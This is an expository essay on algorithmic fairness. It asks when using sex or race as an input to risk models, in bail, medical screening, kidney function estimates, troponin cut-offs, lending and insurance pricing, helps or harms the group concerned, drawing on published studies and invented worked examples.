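Using sex in the score helps women in the invented county because five conditions hold there: men and women with the same record differ in risk, women have the lower risk, the recorded outcomes are accurate, the estimates for women are reliable, and the court's threshold lies between the estimate that ignores sex and the one that uses it. If any condition fails, using the attribute may change nothing or may harm the group.

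### Five conditions

Knowing the group can make predictions more accurate only if the groups still differ after the model has accounted for its other inputs. Kentucky's PSA data show almost no such difference for new arrests, so adding sex to the tool would not make those predictions more accurate and might fit them to chance variation in the data.

The difference must also favor the group, and whether it does depends on what people want from the decision. Almost every defendant wants to go free, including those who would reoffend, so a more accurate score helps defendants whose estimated risk it lowers and hurts those whose estimated risk it raises. Patients usually want the correct answer, so a more accurate score can help all of them.

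Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give two examples from diabetes screening. They expect screening to benefit patients whose risk is above 1.5%. With a model that ignores race and ethnicity, a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 has an estimated risk of 1.15%, although close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes. A 40-year-old white patient with a body mass index of 20.5 has an estimated risk of 1.9%, although only 1.3% of similar white patients have the disease. If the model includes race and ethnicity, the Asian patient gets a useful test and the white patient avoids an unnecessary one.

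Both decisions change because the threshold lies between the estimate that ignores group membership and the one that uses it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that ignoring race and ethnicity would deny a worthwhile test to nearly 14% of Asian patients and give about 9% of white patients a test whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

The recorded outcome must also be equally accurate for each group. Suppose 10% of the men and 10% of the women with certain symptoms have heart disease, but doctors diagnose 90% of the men's cases and only 60% of the women's. The recorded rates are then 9% for men and 6% for women. If there are as many women as men, a blind model estimates 7.5% for everyone, while a sex-aware model estimates 6% for women, which is further from their true rate. A clinic that tests patients whose estimated risk is above 7% would test all the women if it used the blind model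 and none of them if it used the sex-aware one. Lenient policing of women could make a sex-aware risk score understate their risk in the same way, although the women would then go free and the harm would fall on their victims.

Finally, the developer needs enough data on the group. Suppose six of every seven people with a certain record are men, and the true risks are 45% for men and 40% for women. The blind score overstates the women's risk by 4.3 percentage points. A rate calculated from the women alone avoids this built-in error but varies by chance, and with 30 women it will typically be off by about nine points. The women's own rate has a lower average squared error than the blind score only when the developer has data on at least about 110 women. In the county's high band, where the gap between the sexes is 30 points, four women would be enough.

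### Why extra information can make a model worse

In theory, learning something new can't worsen the best possible decisions on average. Let t be the court's threshold. Detaining a person whose risk is r brings a net benefit proportional to r − t, and releasing them brings none. For people with details x, the best average results are:

knowing sex: P(man | x) × max(0, m(x) − t) + P(woman | x) × max(0, w(x) − t)

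not knowing sex: max(0, blind score − t)

A court that knows each person's sex can always ignore it, so knowing it can't reduce the overall benefit. In the county's high band, the benefit is 12.9 points per person if the court knows their sex and 10.7 if it doesn't. By the court's own measure, knowing sex can't reduce the benefit for either men or women, because the court can choose the best decision for each group.

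But the argument assumes that the court knows the true risks. A developer has only past cases, and normally picks the formula that makes the fewest errors across all of them. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows how this can hurt a group, using an example with 101 people. The table restates the example in medical terms and compares a model that uses age and sex with one that doesn't.

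| Group | Have the disease | Don't have it | Errors without age and sex | Errors with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 |

Without age or sex, the model does best by predicting that nobody is ill. A model that uses both adds fixed numbers of points for being young and for being female, and either is enough for a prediction of disease. This is correct for young men and older women. Young women get both sets of points, so the model wrongly predicts that all 24 are ill. Total errors still fall by more than half, so a developer who looked only at the total would think the change had worked. A model with separate points for each of the four groups would make no errors.

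Choosing between models by their total errors can also leave a group no better off. In another of their examples, a model that uses group membership can include only one of two medical tests. The first would reduce total errors from 40 to 25 but leave group A's errors at 20. The second would halve group A's errors but reduce the total only to 30. A developer who wants the lowest total will choose the first test, which doesn't help group A.

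### Separate models and two guarantees

Training a separate model for each group, as PATTERN's developers did for men and women, avoids the problem with fixed points. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) shows how much accuracy a single model can lose. Suppose men with a prior conviction always reoffend and men without one never do, while the opposite is true of women. A model that adds up points must give a conviction the same weight for both sexes, so it will misjudge at least one of the four kinds of people, or a quarter of everyone if the four are equally common. Separate models for men and women would classify everyone correctly.

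Real groups are rarely opposites, and separate models have less data to learn from. Dwork and colleagues suggest letting a small group's model borrow cases from the other groups, at a reduced weight. The model then minimizes

n × (error rate inside the group) + θ × N × (error rate outside it)

where n and N are the numbers of people inside and outside the group. If θ is 0, the model ignores outsiders, and if θ is 1, it counts everyone equally. The best value is 0 for a large group. For a small group it is higher, especially if models that work well for others also tend to work well for that group.

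They tested the method on more than 40 public datasets, with an arbitrary yes-or-no attribute standing in for sex or race. It often reduced errors and much less often increased them. But without the borrowed cases, separate models did significantly worse on some datasets than a single model that included the attribute.

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, propose two guarantees that separate models should meet before anyone uses them. Let R(g, h) be the share of group g that model h gets wrong. For every group g:

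- Rationality: R(g, own model) ≤ R(g, pooled model)
- Envy-freeness: R(g, own model) ≤ R(g, any other group's model)

The pooled model is trained on data from everyone but does not use the protected attribute. If both guarantees hold, a group whose members want accurate predictions has no reason to hide its membership or lie about it.

These guarantees differ from a demand for equal accuracy, which a developer can satisfy by making predictions worse. Ustun and colleagues describe two groups with opposite patterns, one slightly larger than the other. The pooled model follows the larger group's pattern, so it gets 33% of the larger group and 67% of the smaller group wrong. If the developer requires a single model to be equally accurate for both groups, it gets half of each group wrong. Separate models get 33% of each group wrong.

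The invented county's sex-aware score meets both guarantees. The court makes an error when it detains someone who would not reoffend or releases someone who would. With a 55% threshold, its error rate for women is about 27% with the blind score and 23% with the aware one. The error rate for men is 36.5% with either score. If the court scored women as men, its error rate for women would be 27%, and if it scored men as women, its error rate for men would be 48.5%.

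Yet every man with a high record would rather be scored as a woman, because the court would then release him. The guarantees match people's preferences only if people want accurate scores. Ustun and colleagues were thinking of medicine, and they consider equal treatment or equal outcomes more suitable for hiring and sentencing. If a sex-aware risk score meets both guarantees, it is not needlessly inaccurate for men, but that does not address a man's objection to the use of his sex.

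To meet the guarantees, Ustun and colleagues split the population step by step, for example by sex and then by age, and discard any arrangement that makes a group significantly worse off in test data. This method produced no significant violations in the five datasets they tried, including two built from ProPublica's COMPAS data. By contrast, training a separate logistic regression for each of six groups in the COMPAS data on arrests produced three violations.

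The number of models also differed between the two COMPAS datasets. For arrests, the procedure produced two models for the six groups, and the group that gained most had an error rate 2.2 points lower than with the pooled model. For violent crime, it produced six models, and the largest gain was 14.4 points. The researchers had rebalanced the data to make the outcomes more even, so a court should not expect gains of the same size.

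### Clinical models that made some groups worse off

Suriyakumar and colleagues check whether medical models meet the same two guarantees. In one case, they predicted sleep apnea in 1,152 patients using models with and without age and sex as inputs. Including these attributes reduced the overall error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error rate fell from 38.1% to 26.8% for women under 30, but rose from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30 and from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60. The harm was small in absolute terms, with about one more mistake among the 49 young men and three more among the 123 older women.

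They then examined six clinical datasets, covering problems such as sleep apnea, heart disease and death in intensive care. The usual approach is a logistic regression that adds fixed points for each attribute. In four of the six datasets, this gave at least one group a significantly higher error rate than the generic model or another group's predictions would have. When the researchers measured calibration instead, at least one group fared significantly worse in five of the six.

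The effect of using separate models for each group varied widely between datasets. Among 25,366 intensive-care patients, separate models lowered the overall error rate by 3.2 percentage points, and no group's rate rose by more than 0.6 points. Among 7,797 patients grouped by age and HIV status, they lowered the overall rate by only 0.4 points and raised one group's rate by 23.3 points. Suriyakumar and colleagues found no method that was safe for every dataset, and they conclude that the most reliable way to avoid harming a group is to check whether the method harms it.

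They also predicted which of 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury would die in intensive care. Adding sex and race lowered the error rate by 1.4 percentage points overall and by 8.1 for white men, but raised it by 2.7 for Black men and 1.9 for men classed as "other". These men classed as "other" would have received more accurate predictions by reporting any other race. The model was wrong about 55.5% of Black women, worse than tossing a coin, and a model trained only on Black women would have cut that figure by more than 30 points. So a model that uses group membership crudely can harm a group that would benefit a lot from a better use of the same information.

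#### The difficulty of detecting harm in small groups

Harm is hardest to check for where it is most likely. Suppose that using age and sex raises the error rate for men under 30 by 2.8 percentage points, and that the two sleep apnea models give different predictions for one man in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting the harm at the 10% significance level, researchers would need about 570 young men in the test data. Suriyakumar and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing, which would leave about ten young men in the test data.

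Guaranteeing that no harm exists takes far more data than detecting it. Ustun and colleagues derive a group size that is always large enough for both guarantees to hold with a chosen probability. This size grows with the inverse square of the group's advantage in the training data, so halving the advantage quadruples the number of people needed. For two groups, 1,000 candidate models, a five-point advantage and 90% confidence, the formula gives roughly 180,000 people per group. This is a worst-case figure. Much smaller groups would usually be enough, but nobody can be sure of that in advance.

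Someone must therefore decide what to do when the data are inconclusive. *Fairness without Harm* uses a procedure that assumes a model meets the guarantees unless the test data show otherwise. The paper calls this an optimistic view and mentions that a developer could instead require evidence of a benefit before splitting the groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend not asking for sensitive information, such as HIV status, unless it demonstrably improves predictions. Requiring evidence of a benefit seems safer for a small group, but it would delay improvements for groups too small to supply the evidence. Most criminal records include enough women for researchers to measure how using sex affects women as a whole, but too few women at high risk of violence to measure how it affects them.

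Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) warn in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* that training a separate model for every combination of sex, race and age is unrealistic, because many combinations have too few people. Their algorithm instead finds groups in the data without using anyone's demographic details. It trains one model to sort people into groups and another to make predictions for each group. In their experiments, the algorithm could outperform methods that used the protected attributes.

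But their version of the two guarantees covers only the groups the algorithm finds, not men and women. It also can't correct the error in Broward, because it still gives men and women with identical records the same score.

### Training with the attribute and hiding it at scoring

A developer can use sex in training but not in scoring just to keep the weights on other inputs accurate. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines methods that also use sex only in training, but do so to adjust the weights until the model selects men and women at similar rates.

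They simulated 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had 5, and past employers had hired on experience alone. Women also had longer hair, which was irrelevant to the job. After training with a method of this kind, the model hired men and women at nearly the same rate by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom past employers would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

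A model that isn't given applicants' sex can reach the target for women's hiring rate only by scoring applicants higher for traits that are more common among women. As a result, it no longer ranks women by how qualified they are, and a woman whose traits resemble a typical man's is worse off than if the developer had done nothing.

Lipton and colleagues found the same effect with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's program in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers simulated past bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other inputs only weakly predicted an applicant's sex. Training with the hidden attribute turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of 5 women whose files looked more like men's.

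The method also narrowed the gap between men's and women's admission rates less than openly using sex would have. It raised women's rate from 71.4% of men's to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to almost 100% with a loss of less than 1% in accuracy.

Lipton and colleagues prove that this advantage is general. Once a university has decided how many men and women to admit, it makes the fewest mistakes by using all the available information to choose the most promising applicants of each sex. A university using a model that doesn't take sex as an input can admit the same numbers, but unless it picks exactly the same people, it rejects some applicants in favor of less promising ones of the same sex.

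If the other inputs reveal everyone's sex, a flexible enough model can infer it and match the results of separate cut-offs. The model then satisfies anti-classification only formally. Lipton and colleagues add that these methods reward developers for collecting inputs that predict sex, even if those inputs don't help predict the outcome. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that the incentives these methods create could amplify the injustices the methods are supposed to correct.

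If a legislature asked for fewer women in jail but forbade courts to consider a defendant's sex, it would push developers towards proxies for sex, like the job history in the invented county.

### Race and college admissions

Hidden-attribute training builds a fairness goal into the prediction, and Lipton and colleagues point out that this makes the meaning of the scores unclear. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue for keeping the goal separate from the prediction. In their view, a college that wants to admit more Black students should still use the most accurate prediction of how applicants will do, including race as an input if it improves accuracy. The college can then pursue its goal by setting different cut-offs for different groups.

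They support this with an example from college admissions, in which including variables such as race improved both equity and efficiency. Better predictions can identify which Black applicants are most likely to succeed, so a college can admit more Black students while giving up less academic performance.

Suppose a college has decided to admit 20 of its 40 Black applicants. Half of the 40 have high grades and lower test scores, and 80% of them would graduate. The other half have lower grades and high test scores, and 60% of them would graduate. Among white applicants, who make up most of the data, test scores predict graduation better than grades do. A race-blind model therefore ranks the Black applicants with high test scores first, and 12 of the 20 it selects graduate. A race-aware model selects the Black applicants with high grades, and 16 of the 20 graduate. The college could also use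 the race-aware model to admit more Black students and still produce as many graduates as it would with the race-blind model.

The gain comes from reordering applicants within a group. If using race only raised or lowered every Black applicant's predicted success by the same amount, their order would stay the same, and a college with a separate cut-off for each group would admit the same students whether or not its model used race.

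## Do the same gains appear in medicine, lending and insurance?

Knowing a person's race or sex can improve the predictions that doctors, lenders and insurers make, but a better prediction doesn't always help the group it describes. Using race in diabetes screening helps Asian and white patients a little. In kidney care, an adjustment for race kept some Black patients off the transplant list. When insurers are banned from using sex, women pay more for car insurance but receive larger pensions.

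### Diabetes screening

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that ignoring race and ethnicity in diabetes screening leads to the wrong advice for some Asian and white patients. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) estimated how much harm these mistakes cause. They used a national health survey of about 18,000 American adults to compare a model based on age and body mass index with one that also included race and ethnicity.

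The first model was badly calibrated. It gave about a million Asian American adults a 1% risk of diabetes, but about 2% of them have it, which is about 20,000 cases rather than the predicted 10,000. Adding ten more inputs, including waist size, income and family history, did not remove the error.

Coots and colleagues valued the better predictions by setting the cost of a test at 1 unit and the benefit of finding a case at 70. Testing someone with risk r then has a net benefit of 70r − 1, which is positive when r is above about 1.4%. If the money, time and inconvenience of a test add up to $100, failing to test a person with a 2% risk loses $40 on average.

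| Group | Same decision with either model | Average gain per person from using race and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

The gains are small because most people get the same advice from both models, and the rest are close to the point where a test becomes worth having. Among patients whose advice changes, the average gain is about $48 for Asian patients and $23 for white patients. Coots and colleagues conclude that the clinical benefits may not justify using race if doing so causes serious harm, such as reducing patients' trust in doctors.

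Sex matters more in a bail decision than race does here, although the two cases are very similar in structure. In the invented county, the sex-aware score changes the decision for 40 of the 200 women, or 20%, compared with 16% of Asian patients here. Detaining one of those 40 women causes a net loss of about a quarter of the harm of detention, and giving an Asian patient the wrong advice causes an average loss of about half the cost of a test. The gain seems trivial for the patients and important for the women mainly because jail is so much worse than a blood test.

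A clinic that used race to equalize screening rates could also hurt Asian patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that a clinic testing the riskiest 85% of each group would test white patients with a risk above roughly 1%, but Asian patients only if their risk was above roughly 2.5%. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would go untested even though the clinic had estimated the risk correctly.

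### When treatment is scarce

*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to three other diseases. In the table, one unit is the benefit of treating or screening one person who needs it, before subtracting costs.

| Disease and intervention | Risk threshold | Same decision with either model | Net benefit of the blind model, per 10,000 people | Extra net benefit from using race |
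|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, statins | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer, preventive drugs | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer, CT scan | 2% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The group that gained most from including race differed by disease. For heart disease, Black patients gained most because the blind model understated their risk. For breast cancer, Asian women gained most because the blind model overstated their risk, and including race spared some of them drugs they didn't need. No group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people in any of the three cases.

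To get these figures, the researchers treated the estimates of existing models that include race as correct, and averaged them across races to produce the blind scores. This assumption meant that using race could never do harm in the study. A blind model built from scratch, with additional inputs, might also come closer to the race-aware one than the averages did.

The gains grow when there isn't enough treatment for everyone who would benefit, because people near the cut-off then have a lot to lose from a wrong decision. If doctors could give statins only to people with a risk above 12%, about the riskiest quarter, using race would add about 80 units per 10,000 to the 533 that Black patients would get from the blind model. In the diabetes example, if only the riskiest half of Americans could have a test, the cut-off would be about 6%, and wrongly turning away a patient at that level would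 cost $320 on average.

Scarcity also means treating one person leaves another untreated. A more accurate heart model would move some Black patients up the list and some white, Hispanic and Asian patients down. The total benefit would rise, but unlike in ordinary screening, some patients who would have benefited from a statin would no longer get one.

### Two studies of colorectal cancer

Coots and colleagues assume in their studies that the race-aware estimates are right or nearly right. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested race-aware models against patients' actual outcomes in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* and found more mixed results.

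Researchers studied 4,230 people who had surgery for colorectal cancer in Southern California. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of white patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of the other groups. A model that predicts recurrence helps doctors decide who needs frequent check-ups, and the researchers assumed that doctors would offer these check-ups to anyone with a risk above 5%.

Adding race and letting its effect vary with cancer stage improved calibration for Black patients. Without race, the model's estimates were too high for low-risk Black patients and too low for high-risk ones. But the benefits were uneven at the 5% threshold. In the table, net benefit is each model's benefit as a share of the greatest possible benefit, and "Asian" includes Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients.

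| Group | Recurrences missed, without race | With race | Needless check-ups, without race | With race | Net benefit, without race | With race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% | 65.7% | 67.5% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% | 62.7% | 60.4% |

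A 5% threshold implies that missing one recurrence is as bad as giving 19 people a needless course of check-ups. Among the 490 Asian patients, using race catches about five more recurrences and adds about 75 needless courses. This is a small net gain, because 75 needless courses are about as bad as four missed recurrences. Among the 554 Black patients, using race catches about one more recurrence and adds about 47 needless courses, which is a net loss. About 6% of the additional Asian patients flagged had a recurrence, compared with only about 2% of the additional Black patients, which is well below the threshold.

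Khor and colleagues emphasize that including race improved predictions for minority patients and made the model fairer on several measures. But in their figures, total net benefit fell from 65.4% to 64.6%. For Hispanic patients, frequent check-ups for everyone would have had a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than any of the models. These differences come from only a few recurrences in each group, so they don't show that using race would help Asian patients or harm Black patients. Still, better calibration on average does not guarantee better decisions at a particular threshold.

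Fitting a separate model for each group lowered the AUC for every group, with the largest falls for minority patients. There were only about 60 recurrences among the Asian patients, too few to estimate a full set of weights.

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) describes how using race can also help when an input is less reliable for one group. Doctors use a family history of colorectal cancer as a warning sign, but a patient may not know about a relative's cancer, or the doctor may not ask. Among 77,836 adults in the American South, Black participants were more likely than white participants to say they didn't know their family history. They were also less likely to report a relative with the disease, although they developed it slightly more often themselves.

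A recorded family history raised a white participant's odds of cancer by about 80% and made almost no difference for a Black participant. A model that excludes race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, and it estimated a 26% increase in odds. It therefore lowered its risk estimate too much for Black participants who reported no family history. With race included, the model gave those participants 1.38 times the odds of white participants with no family history.

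This changed who would be screened first. Black participants made up 69.1% of the sample but only 66.1% of the half that the race-blind model rated riskiest. The race-aware model raised that figure to 74.4% and was better calibrated for both groups, although the overall AUC rose only from 60.6% to 61.3%. Zink and colleagues did not measure how many more cancers doctors would find. They warn that adjusting for race can't fix a model trained on a biased outcome, and they say the better solution is to record patients' histories properly.

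### The kidney equation

In kidney care, including race made Black patients look healthier, and that delayed treatment for some of them.

Doctors use a patient's level of creatinine, a waste product, together with age and sex to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The result is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate. A standard equation introduced in 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had better filtration, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level.

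In the United States, a patient can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when the rate falls to 20. When the equation gave a white patient a rate of 18, it gave a Black patient with the same age, sex and blood test result a rate of about 21. The Black patient's kidneys therefore had to get worse before their waiting time could start.

Coots and colleagues note that a race-free equation has since largely replaced the old one. In 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to identify Black candidates who had lost waiting time because of the old equation and to credit them with that time.

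The adjustment could do this harm even if it was accurate. Khor and colleagues cite research showing that equations without race underestimate filtration in Black patients compared with white patients. That error helps Black patients who need a transplant, because they are better off with a low estimate of their kidney function. A sex-blind risk score makes the same kind of error about women, but it hurts them.

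The same error could also hurt the patient when doctors use the filtration rate to set drug doses. If the estimate is too low, they might prescribe too little of a drug or rule it out altogether.

Filtration may also be the wrong thing to measure. Khor and colleagues cite evidence that dropping race shrinks the apparent gap between Black and white patients in the risk of kidney failure and death. They see this as a drawback because it could distract from a real disparity, but it could be an advantage for a transplant queue. If Black patients lose their kidneys sooner than white patients with the same filtration rate, the old equation understated how urgently they needed a transplant, even though it measured filtration well.

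Kidney specialists can leave race out of the equation for estimating kidney function with little loss of accuracy if they measure cystatin C in the blood as well as creatinine. Courts have no comparable measurement to use in place of sex when predicting recidivism.

Removing race from both models used in some lung cancer screening programs would have opposing effects on Black patients' eligibility. The first model predicts who will get lung cancer, and it finds more Black patients eligible if it includes race. But screening is also worth more to people who would otherwise live longer, so these programs use a second model to predict death from any cause. According to *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models*, removing race from that second model would make more Black patients eligible and fewer Hispanic and Asian patients.

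### Heart attacks and the limits of a better diagnosis

Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. Healthy women have less troponin than healthy men, so a cut-off that suits men can miss damage in women. In one study described in *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin*, a level of 10 nanograms per liter was associated with 9.7 times the risk of a heart attack, stroke or death from heart disease in women, and 5.6 times the risk in men, compared with no detectable troponin.

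A Scottish trial called High-STEACS tested what happens when hospitals take this difference into account. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for 48,282 patients at ten hospitals. At first, doctors used an older test with the same cut-off for women and men, either 40 or 50 nanograms per liter. Each hospital then switched at a randomly assigned time to a more sensitive test with a cut-off of 16 for women and 34 for men.

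The change increased the number of women identified as having heart damage by 42% and the number of men by 6%. About 13% of the newly identified women had another heart attack or died of heart disease within a year, compared with 2% of women below the cut-off.

Yet Lee and colleagues found no clear change in women's outcomes after adjusting for differences between the patients. Before the switch, 18% of women with heart damage had another heart attack or died of heart disease within a year, compared with 17% afterwards.

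One likely reason is that doctors treated women differently from men. After the switch, 15% of women with heart damage had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 34% of men. Some of this difference was appropriate, because women's heart damage more often had causes that the procedure wouldn't help. But even among patients with the classic kind of heart attack, caused by disease in the heart's arteries, 35% of women and 57% of men had the procedure. The procedure also seemed to benefit women less, but that comparison is unreliable because the patients doctors choose to treat differ from those they don't.

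One year of follow-up may also have been too short. *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay* followed the same patients for five years. Among those identified only by the new test, most of them women, there were fewer heart attacks and deaths after the switch than before it.

Neither result isolates the effect of using sex, because the hospitals changed the test and the cut-offs together. The sensitive test with a single cut-off of 26 would have found some of the additional women anyway. A Canadian trial, CODE-MI, was designed to compare the same sensitive tests with and without a lower cut-off for women. Observational studies so far offer only limited support for separate cut-offs. In a Swedish registry of 12,489 patients, also described in *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin*, sex-specific cut-offs increased diagnoses but had no major effect on later heart problems.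 Montgomery, Ashburn and Snavely (2025), in *Sex‐specific high‐sensitivity troponin T cut‐points have similar safety but lower efficacy*, found that separate cut-offs were about as safe as shared ones in American hospitals but less effective, which in this field usually means that doctors could send fewer patients home early.

The international definition of a heart attack published in August 2026 nevertheless uses sex-specific limits to define heart damage (Nedungadi, 2026, *Top Things to Know*). The trade publication HCPLive (2026) reports that these limits were adopted because uniform ones systematically miss damage in women. That is a good reason to change the diagnosis, but High-STEACS suggests that women will gain much less than they could unless doctors also change what they do after diagnosis.

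### Lending

Lending looks more like bail than like medicine, because applicants want the lender to think their risk is low. Women often repay more reliably than men with similar applications, so a model that ignores sex tends to overstate women's risk.

In an invented example, 700 men and 300 women submit loan applications that are identical except for sex, and 12% of the men and 8% of the women would default. A model that ignores sex gives everyone a risk of 10.8%, so a lender that accepts only applicants with a risk below 10% would refuse them all. If the model included sex, the lender would accept the 300 women and make more money, and the men would be no worse off. If the lender's limit were 11%, however, it would accept everyone using the sex-blind model but refuse the 700 men using the model that includes sex.

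American lenders can't make this correction because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, forbid them to consider sex when judging creditworthiness. They may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as the system doesn't count old age against the applicant. For most consumer loans other than mortgages, lenders generally can't even ask for an applicant's sex, which makes it hard to check whether their models overstate women's risk.

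Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) used a large public dataset of loans to simulate the effects of such rules in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*. In the simulations, banning the use of sex substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profits. Machine-learning models produced less discrimination than traditional statistical ones. Using a guess at each applicant's sex, based on other information, also reduced discrimination, which suggests that the ban pushes lenders towards a less accurate substitute for applicants' actual sex.

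The size of the problem varies. In the American personal loans that Coots, Bartlett and colleagues studied, the model that ignored sex overstated women's risk only slightly.

Regulation B has long allowed lenders to use sex openly in one way, by setting up special-purpose credit programs for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit, such as women starting businesses. Lenders can ask applicants whether they belong to the group. These programs don't correct anyone's risk score, but they can compensate for one that is too high. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rule, proposed to stop for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programs. Under such a rule, a bank could not use sex to correct an overstated risk or to compensate for it.

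### Insurance and pensions

A lender can also use risk to set an interest rate instead of deciding whether to lend. If the model ignores sex, every woman then pays slightly too much and every man slightly too little. Insurers nearly always use risk to set prices, so banning the use of sex moves money between men and women, in a direction that depends on the product.

The table uses invented figures and assumes equal numbers of male and female customers, no interest and no profit for the insurer. An annuity is a contract that turns savings into a yearly income for life. In this example, women live for 24 years after buying one and men for 20.

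| Product | Women's price or income, using sex | Men's | Same for both | Effect of a ban on women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurance, per year | $600 | $1,000 | $800 | Pay $200 more |
| Life insurance, per year | $200 | $300 | $250 | Pay $50 more |
| Annuity, yearly income from $100,000 | $4,167 | $5,000 | $4,545 | Receive $378 more |

The last two rows both reflect that women live longer than men on average. A life insurer pays out when a customer dies, so women cost it less to cover. An annuity provider makes payments until the customer dies, so women cost it more. Banning the use of this difference in pricing therefore makes women pay more for life insurance and less for annuities.

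In the leading American case, *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had required female employees to contribute about 15% more than men for the same monthly pension, because women would on average collect it for longer. The Supreme Court held that this violated the federal ban on sex discrimination in employment. It accepted that women as a group live longer, but reasoned that the law protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. Five years later, in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris*, the Court also barred employers from collecting equal contributions from men and women and then paying women less each month.

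These rulings helped women at men's expense. If the Court had applied the same principle to an employer's life insurance plan that charged women less, women would have paid more. Manhart applied only to employers, so it did not stop insurers from using sex to price annuities they sold directly to the public.

The European Union went further and, since December 21, 2012, has barred insurers from charging new customers different prices because of their sex. A 2004 directive had already required equal prices for men and women but let countries make an exception where reliable data showed that sex affected risk. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged the exception, and the European Court of Justice struck it down in 2011. The ruling covers car insurance, life insurance and annuities bought by individuals, so it can raise a woman's car and life insurance premiums while also raising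 her annuity payments.

It directly affected annuities, because providers now had to offer the same income to a man and a woman with the same age, savings and health. Men's losses are harder to measure because annuity incomes also change with interest rates.

Car insurers had more ways to adjust, since they could still base prices on a driver's car, mileage and occupation. The economist Stephen McDonald compared British prices before and after the ruling and found signs that, for young drivers, insurers had raised prices for jobs held mostly by men relative to jobs held mostly by women. Women in typically female jobs therefore kept part of their discount. A young woman who worked as a builder could pay more both because the insurer could no longer consider her sex and because it considered her job. A device that records speed and braking would serve her better, because it measures how she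 drives.

Insurance customers can also decline to buy, while defendants can't opt out of risk scores. If annuities become a bad deal for men, some will keep their savings instead. Women will then make up a larger share of the customers, and the insurer will have to pay everyone less each year. In the example, if all the men left, women would be back at $4,167 a year and the ban would have gained them nothing. A compulsory workplace pension like the one in Manhart avoids this problem because men can't leave the pool.

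### What separates the cases

Whether using the attribute helped people depended more on whether the correction moved them towards the result they wanted than on whether it was accurate. The pension fund in Manhart was right that women live longer, and the old kidney equation may have estimated filtration better than its replacement, but using the attribute didn't help in either case. Women seeking bail, loans or car insurance want to be rated as low risks, and using sex lowers their estimated risk. Women buying annuities would be better off if the insurer underestimated how long they will live, which using sex prevents.

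It also matters whether better information creates a benefit or only shifts it from one group to another. In diabetes screening, a white patient can skip an unnecessary test without depriving an Asian patient of a useful one. In car insurance, most of what women save comes from men paying more. Bail and lending fall in between. A more accurate score can help a court release a low-risk woman or a lender approve a reliable borrower without harming any man, but at other thresholds it leads to men being detained or refused loans.

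This makes it hard to defend a single rule for a whole industry, let alone for every use of prediction. A hospital could reasonably leave race out of its kidney function estimate when deciding who joins the transplant queue, then look for a more accurate measure of the same patient's kidney function before choosing a drug dose.

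## Why is race treated differently from sex?

Women are rearrested less often than men with the same COMPAS or PCRA score. The evidence on race is less consistent. Black and white people with the same PCRA score are rearrested at about the same rate, while PATTERN overstates risk for some racial groups and understates it for others. Arrests are also less reliable for comparing races, because heavier policing of a group can make its members look riskier.

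### The PCRA, where race adds little

*Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) provides the best evidence that a risk score can mean the same thing across races. The study matched 16,537 Black people on federal supervision with the same number of white people by age, sex and type of offense, and followed everyone for at least a year. The table shows the share who were arrested.

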